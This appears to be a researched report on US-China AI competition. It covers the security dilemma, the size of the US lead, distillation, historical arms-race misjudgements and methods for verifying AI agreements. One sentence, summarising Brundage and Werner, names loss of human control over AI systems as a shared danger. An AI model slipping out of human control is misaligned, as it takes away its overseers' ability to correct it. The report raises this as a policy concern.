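# Building AI capability while seeking cooperation with rivals whose intentions are unclear

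## What it means to build and negotiate at the same time

New US limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) by the law firm Holland & Knight. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same day, where Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

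A government follows a two-track strategy when it builds up its own strength while seeking cooperation with a rival it fears. Both the strategy and the dispute over it are much older than AI. Supporters think strength makes agreement possible. Critics answer that a rival who cannot know the government's intentions will judge it by its weapons and discount what it says.

The capability track covers what a state does to gain strength or deny it to a rival. In AI, a state gains strength by training better models, acquiring the specialised chips that provide the processing power (compute) to train and run them, hardening networks against attack, and putting AI to military use. It uses export controls to hold a rival back. The United States introduced its controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, as Singh noted in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, and the November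 rule extended them to foreign data centres that rent compute to Chinese companies.

The engagement track covers a state's efforts to reach understandings with its rival, including talks, warning channels, mutual limits and inspection. The United States and China have so far worked mostly on talks and channels. In September 2026 they established a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI in general, and agreed to open a channel for incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. After Shenzhen, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced an understanding that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI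 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump appeared to reject limits on development itself, telling reporters in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

### The security dilemma and Jervis's two models

The political scientist John Herz introduced the term "security dilemma" in 1950, and Robert Jervis later made it central to the study of international politics. Jervis (1978) wrote in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the steps one state takes to make itself safer often leave others less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states rarely have such harmless options. Britain before 1914 needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that could do that could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. Edward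 Grey, the foreign secretary, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis called the British position half correct, because Germany was building against Britain, but German trade and colonies were also vulnerable to the British fleet.

Leaders who miss this tend to read a rival's alarm as proof of guilt. In 1949 a US senator suggested that only a nation with aggressive plans had cause to fear the treaty that founded NATO. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, and quoted the Biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues.

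In a 1976 book, Jervis set out two opposite accounts of how such misjudgements lead to war. MIT OpenCourseWare's 2017 lecture notes, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, summarize them. In the spiral model, a government threatens or punishes its rival, believing that the rival will then behave better. The rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first government decides that the punishment was too mild and adds more, until two countries with minor differences are close to war. In the deterrence model, a government makes concessions, believing that they will satisfy the rival. The rival concludes that its threats produced the concessions and makes new threats. When the conceding government finally stands firm, the rival assumes the warning is a bluff and goes too far.

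Suppose Beijing asks Washington to relax its chip controls. If Chinese leaders are security seekers, who build AI mainly because they fear American power and would stop if they felt safe, a refusal confirms their fear and gives them a reason to build faster. If they are expansionists, who want gains at others' expense even when they are safe, a refusal denies them the means to pursue those gains, while agreeing teaches them that pressure works. The MIT notes also allow for situations in which carrots and sticks both work or both fail, but the choice between them matters most when one works and the other backfires.

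The same notes give tests for when firmness is safer, including whether the rival is an aggressor and knows it, and whether its demand is cumulative, meaning that getting what it wants increases its power to demand more. Advanced chips fit the second test well, which counts in favour of refusing them even when the rival's motives are unclear. But this does not settle the matter, because a frightened rival will still resent the refusal and prepare accordingly.

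Neither hostility nor conciliation is a safe default. British leaders in the 1930s believed that needless hostility had helped to cause the First World War, and in Jervis's reading this disposed them to treat Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Leaders who cannot tell fear from ambition therefore risk two ruinous errors: provoking a rival that is afraid and appeasing one that is expansionist. Arming while negotiating looks like insurance against both, but the rival sees both policies at once.

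Scholars have found the two models too simple, and Ken Booth and Nicholas Wheeler review their criticism in an essay for Immerman, Labrosse and Trachtenberg's *Tribute to the Life, Scholarship, and Legacy of Robert Jervis* (2022). Some governments seek security but believe they can get it only by expanding, so they also threaten others. Jervis also came to believe that a state's aims can vary by issue. The Cold War superpowers shared an interest in controlling nuclear arms and sometimes recognised it, while each tried to undermine the other elsewhere.

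In *Three Types of Spirals*, the MIT political scientist Stephen Van Evera distinguishes spirals that are blunders from those that are tragedies. In a blunder, a government misunderstands what its rival wants or how it will react to threats. In a tragedy, a government knows that its measures threaten others and expects a hostile response, but sees no other way to be safe. Talks can clear up a blunder, but they do much less for a tragedy, where nobody has misunderstood anything and the remedy has to be different weapons or different risks.

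### Aims, capabilities and actions

A government may be uncertain about its rival's aims, capabilities or actions, and resolving one of these uncertainties can still leave the others.

A rival's aims are the hardest thing to establish. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, observed that both overestimating and underestimating hostility have led to war, and that a state's intentions may be impossible to determine even when all the records are open. Before 1914, two British officials, Eyre Crowe and Thomas Sanderson, disagreed in writing about what Germany wanted. Jervis thought it was still uncertain whether the answer that guided British policy was correct.

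Governments have also badly misjudged capabilities, which seem easier to assess than intentions because weapons can be counted. All the participants in the First World War expected it to be short, and few people in 1940 expected a German armoured offensive to defeat France. In AI, even the size of the American lead over China is a matter of opinion. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that the United States was at least a year ahead, then said maybe a year and a half, then added that some people put it at two.

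Ignorance about actions means not knowing what the rival is doing now, above all whether it is keeping its word. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI is an example, since neither government has explained how it will work in practice, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Verification, which means checking that parties are keeping an agreement, can reduce this kind of ignorance but does little to resolve uncertainty about aims. Jervis pointed out in 1978 that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that a peaceful state will stay peaceful, though it can relieve immediate worries and give warning.

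Governments that don't know a rival's aims often infer them from its capabilities. According to *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (Schaub, 2009), American estimates of an adversary's intent during the Cold War were based on analysis of what it could do, combined with worst-case scenarios. This is an understandable precaution, but capabilities are poor evidence of intent because a frightened state and an ambitious one may buy the same weapons.

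### Two games

Game theorists model this kind of choice with two simple games, the stag hunt and the harsher prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau about hunters who will all eat well if each stays at his post, but who lose the stag if one runs after a rabbit. In the tables below, two states, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or arm. The first number in each cell is A's result and the second is B's, with 4 the best and 1 the worst.

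| Stag hunt | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A arms | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the stag hunt, a player does best by holding back if its rival also holds back, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by arming whatever the rival does.

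A security seeker has the preferences in the first table and an expansionist state has those in the second, so a state that is unsure of its rival's aims does not know which table applies to the rival. But even two security seekers can fail to cooperate, through fear alone. If p is A's estimate of the probability that B will hold back, and the stag hunt's numbers are treated as amounts rather than ranks, then holding back brings A an expected 1 + 3p and arming brings 2 + p. A should therefore hold back only if p is above one half. This threshold depends on how badly a betrayal would hurt A. If A's result when it holds back alone rises from 1 to 1.5, the threshold drops to one third. If that result falls to −2, A needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that B will hold back. Jervis likewise argued that the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma more strongly than anything else.

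Officials do not always consider every combination of their own and their rival's choices. Jervis cited a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author weighed what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

### From the Harmel Report to AI

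NATO's member governments issued the classic statement of the two-track strategy in December 1967. *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967) is usually called the Harmel Report, after Pierre Harmel, the Belgian foreign minister who had proposed a study of the alliance's future. In it, ministers assigned the alliance two functions. The first was to keep enough military strength and political solidarity to deter aggression and defend its members. The second was to use the climate of confidence this created to seek a more stable relationship with the East, in which governments could settle the underlying disputes, above all the division of Germany. The ministers described defence and détente, the relaxation of tensions, as "not contradictory but complementary". But they gave priority to collective defence, which they called necessary for effective policies of détente, and warned that the pursuit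 of détente must not split the alliance.

That warning suggests the formula was also meant to hold the alliance together. NATO's own summary acknowledges that the alliance's existence was in question when Harmel launched the study, and *Détente versus Alliance* (2008) treats the formula as an answer to a crisis of legitimacy. A doctrine that gave the allies a reason to stay together was useful to them whatever its effect in Moscow. The ministers asserted that strength would produce confidence, but did not address how Soviet leaders might interpret that strength. In 1979 NATO linked the two tracks more closely when it decided to deploy new missiles in Europe while offering talks to limit them.

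In April 2025, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and Grace Werner called for a "dual-track strategy" in *America First Meets Safety First*. The United States would compete hard for the lead in AI while working with China against shared dangers: AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks, and loss of human control over AI systems. Brundage and Werner assumed that China will eventually have very powerful AI. They argued that export controls had slowed its progress but could only postpone that outcome.

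Brundage and Werner's engagement track begins with Washington convincing Beijing that it does not mean to use AI to destabilise the Communist Party's rule. A leadership that saw American AI as a threat to its survival might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan, or pour its resources into one national champion. The two sides would then make commitments that each could verify, probably by tracking the use of compute. Brundage and Werner also wanted the United States to fund security work that benefits everyone, such as patching flaws in open-source software. The NATO ministers had put strength first and expected confidence to follow, whereas Brundage and Werner thought Washington would have to build confidence separately. They admitted that capabilities and safety are too deeply intertwined to separate cleanly what to share from what to compete over. Their forecasts of Chinese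 reactions are conjecture, though the spiral model would lead one to expect reactions of this kind.

Critics say that building and negotiating at the same time is incoherent because each undermines the other. If the rival is afraid, chip controls and military programmes will alarm it more than any dialogue reassures it. Jervis warned that coercion is dangerous in the long run because its target is likely to become convinced that the coercing state is aggressive. If the rival is expansionist, it will see the talks as a sign of weakness, which could embolden it to dismiss the warnings that accompany them. Critics can point to the weeks around Shenzhen. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule, and the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Beijing needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls", as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump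 as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump had also voiced suspicion of China, saying in September that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

Defenders reply that a state that can survive betrayal can risk trusting its rivals. It need not react to the first ambiguous sign of menace, and in the stag hunt it can hold back even when its rival is less likely to do the same. They add that rivals can compete over one thing and cooperate over another. Bessent made this argument about the military understanding, which he said had "nothing to do with competition", while insisting that American laboratories keep their lead. Jervis gave the most careful version of the defenders' case, but attached a condition. He wrote that a state is best placed when it would not suffer greatly if others cheated but would lose a great deal if cooperation broke down,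 and when its strength protects it without letting it threaten anyone else.

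## What rivals can know about each other's AI programmes

A government has to estimate how strong its rival is and what it is building before it can judge whether it would survive a betrayal. During the Cold War, American and Soviet analysts could start by counting silos, submarines and bombers, but AI offers much less to count. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls it a technology that "escapes easy counting", and warns that two governments could go to war with each expecting to win. Better information can also add to the danger, since in some formal models a race grows more dangerous when each side knows how close the other is. But a government that knows almost nothing about its rival will struggle to reach any agreement with it.

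### What stays hidden

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, known as weights. Its owner can copy the file, send it abroad or keep it on a private network, and an outside observer cannot tell how capable the model is. Anthropic and OpenAI also often hold back their best models for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. The article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, but describes that figure as a personal estimate. Chinese analysts have the harder task, because they cannot try the models they most need to assess.

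Even a released model is hard to assess, because the result depends heavily on the choice of benchmark, or standard test. In June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models, compares it with Anthropic's Opus 4.8. GLM-5.2 scored 91 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, level with Opus 4.8. It scored 75 per cent against Opus 4.8's 87 on a public test of software repairs, and 42 against 61 on a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in a different language.

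An analyst could select from these results to argue that China had caught up or that it was well behind. Strong models all score near the top of the science test, so it barely separates them. Public tests are also less reliable because developers may train on the questions, by accident or on purpose. Z.ai placed its model's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, whereas CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found the same pattern. It put open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private tests.

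Chips are physical objects, but counting those in China misses the ones Chinese companies rent in other countries. In April 2026 analysts at ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips supplied more than a third of China's compute. By November, using a new model of Chinese supply, they put the share at about a fifth. They think the largest overseas sites, in the Malaysian state of Johor, probably serve Chinese tenants. Intermediaries make the chips harder to trace. US authorities have opened a criminal investigation into one of them, Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

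### What outsiders can see

A large data centre is hard to hide. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one place, along with power lines and cooling equipment, and satellites can photograph the site. From its size and power supply, analysts can estimate how many chips it could run, but not what the chips are doing. National electricity figures are much less useful. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of China's supply, and that the country is short of advanced chips rather than power.

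Analysts also trace the flow of chips through customs data, company accounts and leaks. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, earns 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer it describes as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Models can also contain clues. Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could have obtained those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

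The best evidence about Chinese AI comes from the models themselves. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, explains that most Chinese laboratories publish their source code and weights. CAISI downloaded Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where Z.ai could not watch the tests or alter the model. Chinese analysts cannot download the leading American models, but they can buy access, often through a grey market of foreign resellers, and study the models' answers.

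This traffic gives American companies some information in return. Chinese developers have used American models' answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed 16 million exchanges with its models that it attributed to Chinese companies. Roughly 13 million of them came from a campaign focused on getting models to write software by themselves. In September it attributed 151 million more to Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency publicly accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation the same month, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Washington can tell from the campaigns' targets which skills Chinese laboratories want most, but it learns much less about what they intend to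 do with them.

### How far behind China is

To express the gap in months, analysts find the American model that first matched a Chinese model's score and count the time between the two releases. The match is rarely exact. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had found that in cyber tasks DeepSeek's V4-Pro fell between two American models released three months apart. Fitting a trend line through many models reduces this problem. But as scaling01 acknowledged in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the result then depends on the choice of line, and a trend can hide a sudden jump.

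Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index. The engineer Sebastian Raschka uses a single early version of a different index so that old and new models are scored the same way. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* includes his results. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* give more estimates.

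| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models, from 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI, in Clark | Open-weight and closed models in cyber tasks, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models, November 2026 | up to 9 months |
| ChinaTalk | Chinese and US models, late 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
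| 80,000 Hours | Chinese and US models, December 2026 | 6.5 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Open-weight and closed models, to December 2026 | 2 to 6 months |

The best single estimate of the American lead in released models is six to seven months, and estimates range from about two to nine months. Unreleased American models probably make the true lead longer. Donald Trump's figures of one to two years are higher than all of these estimates.

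Raschka's figure, the lowest, measures the gap between Chinese and American models on the day a Chinese model comes out, when the gap is smallest. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model that was 64 days old, but an American company had released a stronger one by December. The highest figure, nine months, is partly a forecast of what will happen if Chinese companies lose access to rented chips and to distillation. Tom's Hardware also cited an index on which the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, but the index's publisher had recently changed the tests.

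Other sources give the gap as a percentage, which is a difference in scores and cannot be converted into months. Stanford University's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record, which cannot be right if both used the same scale.

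None of these figures shows how fast China could advance alone. American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, calculated that this alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and estimated that distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover half of that lead. By this reasoning, which ChinaTalk adopts, China stays close partly by distilling more advanced American models, so it would slow down if American companies did. There is little evidence about distillation to support the estimate, and American officials cannot check it without knowing much more about how Chinese models are made.

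Opinion about rivals' AI capability has moved much faster than the measurements. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models in a test of website design and ranked third in the world on a general index. A week later, British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. It never gained full control of a target in 41 attempts at writing attack code, whereas the strongest American models did so in an average of 20. The testers used only a few benchmarks and called their results preliminary. By mid-September, newer models had pushed Kimi K3 to ninth on the general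 index.

Qian argues that better measurements would not calm American fears. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". An official who reasons that way will want a longer lead whatever the latest estimate.

### What China wants from AI

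Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the story that China is racing to build superintelligence and so gain lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, agree that China does not yet appear to be racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from American technology companies. Those companies can exaggerate the threat because they know more than the public does, and their interest in light regulation gives them a motive to do so.

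China's published plans fit this view fairly well. The analyst Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that the 2017 national AI plan and the newer "AI Plus" initiative aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare, research, education and government. Luong interprets the free release of Chinese models as an industrial strategy in which more users lead to improvements that attract still more users. But Chan added that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defence.

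Those who think China is racing can point to its companies. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. Wu had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The institute took this as proof that the United States would give China an enormous advantage if it stopped alone.

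Wu's roadmap is good evidence of what one large company wants, or wants its investors to believe. It does not show that the Communist Party has the same goal, though the party could probably stop a project it disliked. The state plans are better evidence of official priorities, but any government would leave a secret weapons programme out of them. As Qian complains, American readers also tend to mistake the ambitions in such documents for achievements. The release of model weights is some evidence against a secret bid for dominance, because a government seeking a decisive lead would have little reason to let companies give away their best models. But openness suits a country that is behind, and Beijing might end it if Chinese models moved ahead.

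Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument about China's public conduct so far is therefore the stronger one. His critics can reply that a hidden programme would leave few public traces, and Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to what China says and does in public. Rendall and colleagues also think that China might start racing if it became convinced that the United States already was. In that case, evidence about China's aims today would be a poor guide to its aims in two years.

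In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, R. David Edelman recalls that around 2020 some defence officials in both Washington and Beijing were close to certain that the other side was putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons. Edelman compares this suspicion to a hallucination, since both sides knew how unreliable AI was at the time. Years of unofficial talks helped bring about a joint statement in November 2024 that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The statement made each side's declared position clear, but neither can inspect the other's command system to confirm that humans are in control.

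Xiao, in *Beyond the AI Race*, warns that when an AI system malfunctions, the other side may mistake the failure for a planned attack and, because these systems act so quickly, have little time to find out. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also argues that talk of a race encourages officials to see defensive measures as offensive. A Chinese government that was racing would also want its rivals to hear this argument, but the argument may still be right.

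### The German bomb and the missile gap

*Why Policy Makers Should Beware Claims of New "Arms Races"* (Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl, 2022) describes two races in which the United States believed its rival was much further ahead than it really was.

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that new work on uranium might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The fear was reasonable, because German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war, and gave up control of the research. The US Army set up the Manhattan Project that August. The project eventually employed more than 100,000 people,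 most of whom joined after Germany had stopped seriously trying to build a bomb.

The Allies first learned that Germany had no atomic bomb from papers that a scientific intelligence mission captured in Strasbourg in November 1944. By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on the German threat. Joseph Rotblat left after learning that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a weapon in July 1945.

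The Allies' decision to start building an atomic bomb is easy to defend, even though their belief that Germany was racing them to it became false. Losing such a race to Hitler would have been far worse than wasting the money, and the Allies had no way to see that the Germans had given up. It is more troubling that the programme hardly changed when the Allies later found out.

American fears of a missile gap began with the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. That December, US intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have up to ten prototype intercontinental missiles sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. By August 1958 it thought the Soviets could have 100 missiles by 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged these fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American spy planes had photographed only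 part of the country, so analysts based their estimates for the rest on what Soviet industry could have produced. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in the 1960 election.

In September 1961, US intelligence used satellite photographs to cut its estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25, which ended the argument over which country was ahead. Even that estimate was too high, since the Soviet Union had only about four operational missiles of this kind. The United States was well ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles during the 1960s.

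American analysts had confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it was building, and had taken Khrushchev at his word. Qian finds similar errors in current American writing about Chinese AI. But two cases cannot show that governments generally overestimate their rivals, especially since Belfield and Ruhl were looking for false alarms. Many American officials underestimated the Soviet atomic programme, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, years earlier than they had expected. The missile gap does show that a new way of observing a rival can correct a large error quickly, even if the buildup continues afterwards.

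### Why states resist inspection

Satellites could count missile launchers without anyone's permission, but AI agreements would probably require a state to let its rival look much more closely at its programme. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, 2020) explains why states so often refuse. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that nobody is cheating, but the same information may show a rival where to strike or how weak the inspected state is.

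They argue that an agreement is possible only if inspectors can learn enough to catch cheating in time without learning so much that the inspected state becomes easier to attack. Inspectors need to learn more when cheating is easy to hide, but a state that depends on secrecy for its protection can safely reveal little. Two governments that would both gain from a limit may therefore have no form of inspection that both can accept.

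Coe and Vaynman tested this against Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the arms competition between the world wars, and the Cold War. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons but kept obstructing United Nations inspectors, partly because Saddam Hussein feared that what they learned would help his enemies attack him. His fear had some basis, since US officials acknowledged in January 1999 that American spies had worked under cover on the inspection teams.

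The United States and the Soviet Union reached their first limits on long-range missiles in 1972, partly because they chose to restrict launchers, which satellites could count. The agreement worked without inspectors, but it did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both sides added more.

AI looks like a difficult case on both counts. The same chips can run a shopping service, train a model or plan a cyber attack, so an inspector has to look closely to tell which they are doing. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argued that arms control is hardest when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike and it is widely used in both the armed forces and the economy. Inspecting AI also risks theft, because someone who gains access to a model's weights can copy the whole model, whereas an inspector cannot carry off a missile. Inspectors might also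 learn how to sabotage a data centre, or where to bomb it.

### Ways to check an AI agreement

Researchers have looked for checks that would answer a narrow question and reveal little else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the Oxford Martin School by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and colleagues, says that an agreement's political prospects may depend on finding such checks. It examines how states could verify several possible agreements. Most proposals focus on compute, because advanced chips come from very few factories and large numbers of them are hard to hide.

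A chip registry would record the owner and location of every advanced chip from the factory onwards. Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. If a state has diverted a share f of its registered chips, the chance that a random sample of n will include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. A sample of 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of exposing a state that has diverted 1 per cent of its chips, whether it owns 100,000 or several million. The registry would reveal the size of a country's programme, which governments might well regard as sensitive.

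The registry's main weakness is chips that were never entered in it. Smuggled chips already exist, and China makes some of its own, so the two governments would first have to agree on a starting count that neither could fully confirm. Software could help track the registered chips. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within ten milliseconds, round trip, must be within 1,000 kilometres of it and cannot be in mainland China. This works only if nobody can extract the chip's secret key and use it to answer from elsewhere. It also doesn't show who is using the chip, so a processor in Johor can pass every location check while training a model for a company in Beijing.

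Rivals could learn more by inspecting data centres. Inspectors could count chips, compare their serial numbers with the registry and examine the cables that connect them. Chips training a large model must exchange huge amounts of data, so an agreement could allow fast connections only within small groups of chips. The chips could still serve customers, but large training runs would be very slow. Counting chips and looking at cables requires no new technology, but it would show a rival the site's layout and physical security.

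In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues described how states might eventually rely less on visits. They set out six largely independent layers of checks, so that one could fail without ruining the whole system. Some use security features inside the chips or separate devices that monitor them from outside. Others rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The devices would confirm that work on the chips matched what their owner had declared, ideally without revealing secrets. But each government would suspect equipment that the other had made. Baker and colleagues concluded that the approach still needed substantial research, particularly to make it withstand tampering by a state.

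Inspectors can check training records to try to establish what a developer has done with its chips. Yonadav Shavit (2023) proposed the basic method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* The developer saves copies of the model's weights at intervals during training, along with the data and code it used. The chips separately store short digital fingerprints of the weights. An inspector picks one of the saved copies, repeats the next stretch of training on a trusted computer, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. A developer that had lied about its data or hidden part of the run would struggle to produce records that passed this check.

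Repeating a developer's training runs to check its records would expose the most sensitive information, because someone has to handle the weights and the training data. A secure computer that both governments trusted could do the check and report only whether the records matched, but the governments would have to build it first. Repeated runs also differ slightly even when the records are honest, so a developer could hide some cheating within the normal variation. The records cover only the training that a developer admits to, so they are of little use without a reliable count of chips.

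Changes in how companies train models have made monitoring harder. Developers used to spend most of their training compute on predicting text, but they now spend much more on later stages, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Qian cites an estimate that these stages took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. Much of that work consists of generating answers, which looks much like serving customers from the outside. Enforcing a rule against large training runs would therefore require closer inspection than in 2024, which raises c in Coe and Vaynman's terms.

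Washington and Beijing could already use satellites, power records and occasional visits to check a limit on the number or location of very large data centres, but they could not yet reliably check a ban on training a particular kind of model. Rendall and colleagues point out that better algorithms will, over time, let developers do more with fewer and more ordinary chips. A system that counts chips will therefore detect less AI development each year unless the permitted number of chips keeps falling.

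## When a defensive buildup looks like a threat

A government that cannot inspect its rival's AI programme can still see new data centres, larger budgets and better models, and has to infer the intentions behind them. Fear can grow even between governments that reason perfectly well. Psychological bias also contributes, such as the habit of treating a rival's alarm as proof of guilt, and many scholars have blamed the fear on it.

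### How a rational rival becomes afraid

In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Andrew Kydd built a mathematical model of an arms race to find out when a buildup should frighten a rational rival. Each of two states is either a security seeker or an expansionist, and knows only its own type. Each receives private intelligence about the other, then decides whether to arm. The intelligence is right more often than wrong, but it can make a peaceful rival look dangerous. Kydd gave an advantage to whichever side attacks first, because two security seekers would otherwise have no reason to fight.

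The model divides security seekers into those that trust the other side and those that fear it. When a spiral occurs, trusting security seekers hold back, fearful ones build for protection and expansionists build for conquest. A state that sees its rival build can therefore rule out only that the rival is a trusting security seeker. This makes it more likely that the rival is expansionist, so the state should become more suspicious. If the rival built only out of fear, this inference is logical but leaves the state further from the truth than its original guess. The rival cannot easily correct the mistake by explaining that it was afraid, because an expansionist would say the same.

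Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Washington is expansionist. Suppose also that an expansionist Washington would launch a large military AI programme with probability 0.95, and a security-seeking one with probability 0.6. These numbers are purely illustrative. Once the programme begins, Beijing's estimate that Washington is expansionist should be

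(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.475 / 0.775 ≈ 61 per cent.

If a security-seeking Washington would have launched the programme with probability 0.9, Beijing's estimate rises only to about 51 per cent. A buildup is weak evidence of aims when almost any government in the same position would build. Restraint can work as a signal because it would be much stronger evidence. In the first version of the example, holding back would cut Beijing's estimate to 11 per cent.

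Jervis argued that governments often cannot infer motives from a rival's forces and therefore assume the worst. Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, objected that this does not follow, because a government that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its estimate of the rival's motives. Glaser's objection applies almost exactly to the 51 per cent case. But Beijing could still have good reason to respond, because Washington is now better armed, whatever its motives.

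The figure of 0.6 is open to bias because it depends on how likely a peaceful American government is to be frightened of China. Chinese leaders who think their country is obviously harmless will put that figure too low. If they think a peaceful American government would have only a one in five chance of feeling it needs such a programme, the same announcement raises their estimate to 83 per cent. American leaders can make the same mistake about China.

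Small changes also accumulate. Three buildups, each as informative as the one in the first version, would raise Beijing's estimate from 50 to 80 per cent, while three like the one in the second version would raise it only to 54. These figures assume that each buildup is a separate decision. A ten-year programme reported every spring is one decision, and an analyst who counts it ten times will greatly overestimate the threat.

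### Mistrust, misperception and misunderstanding

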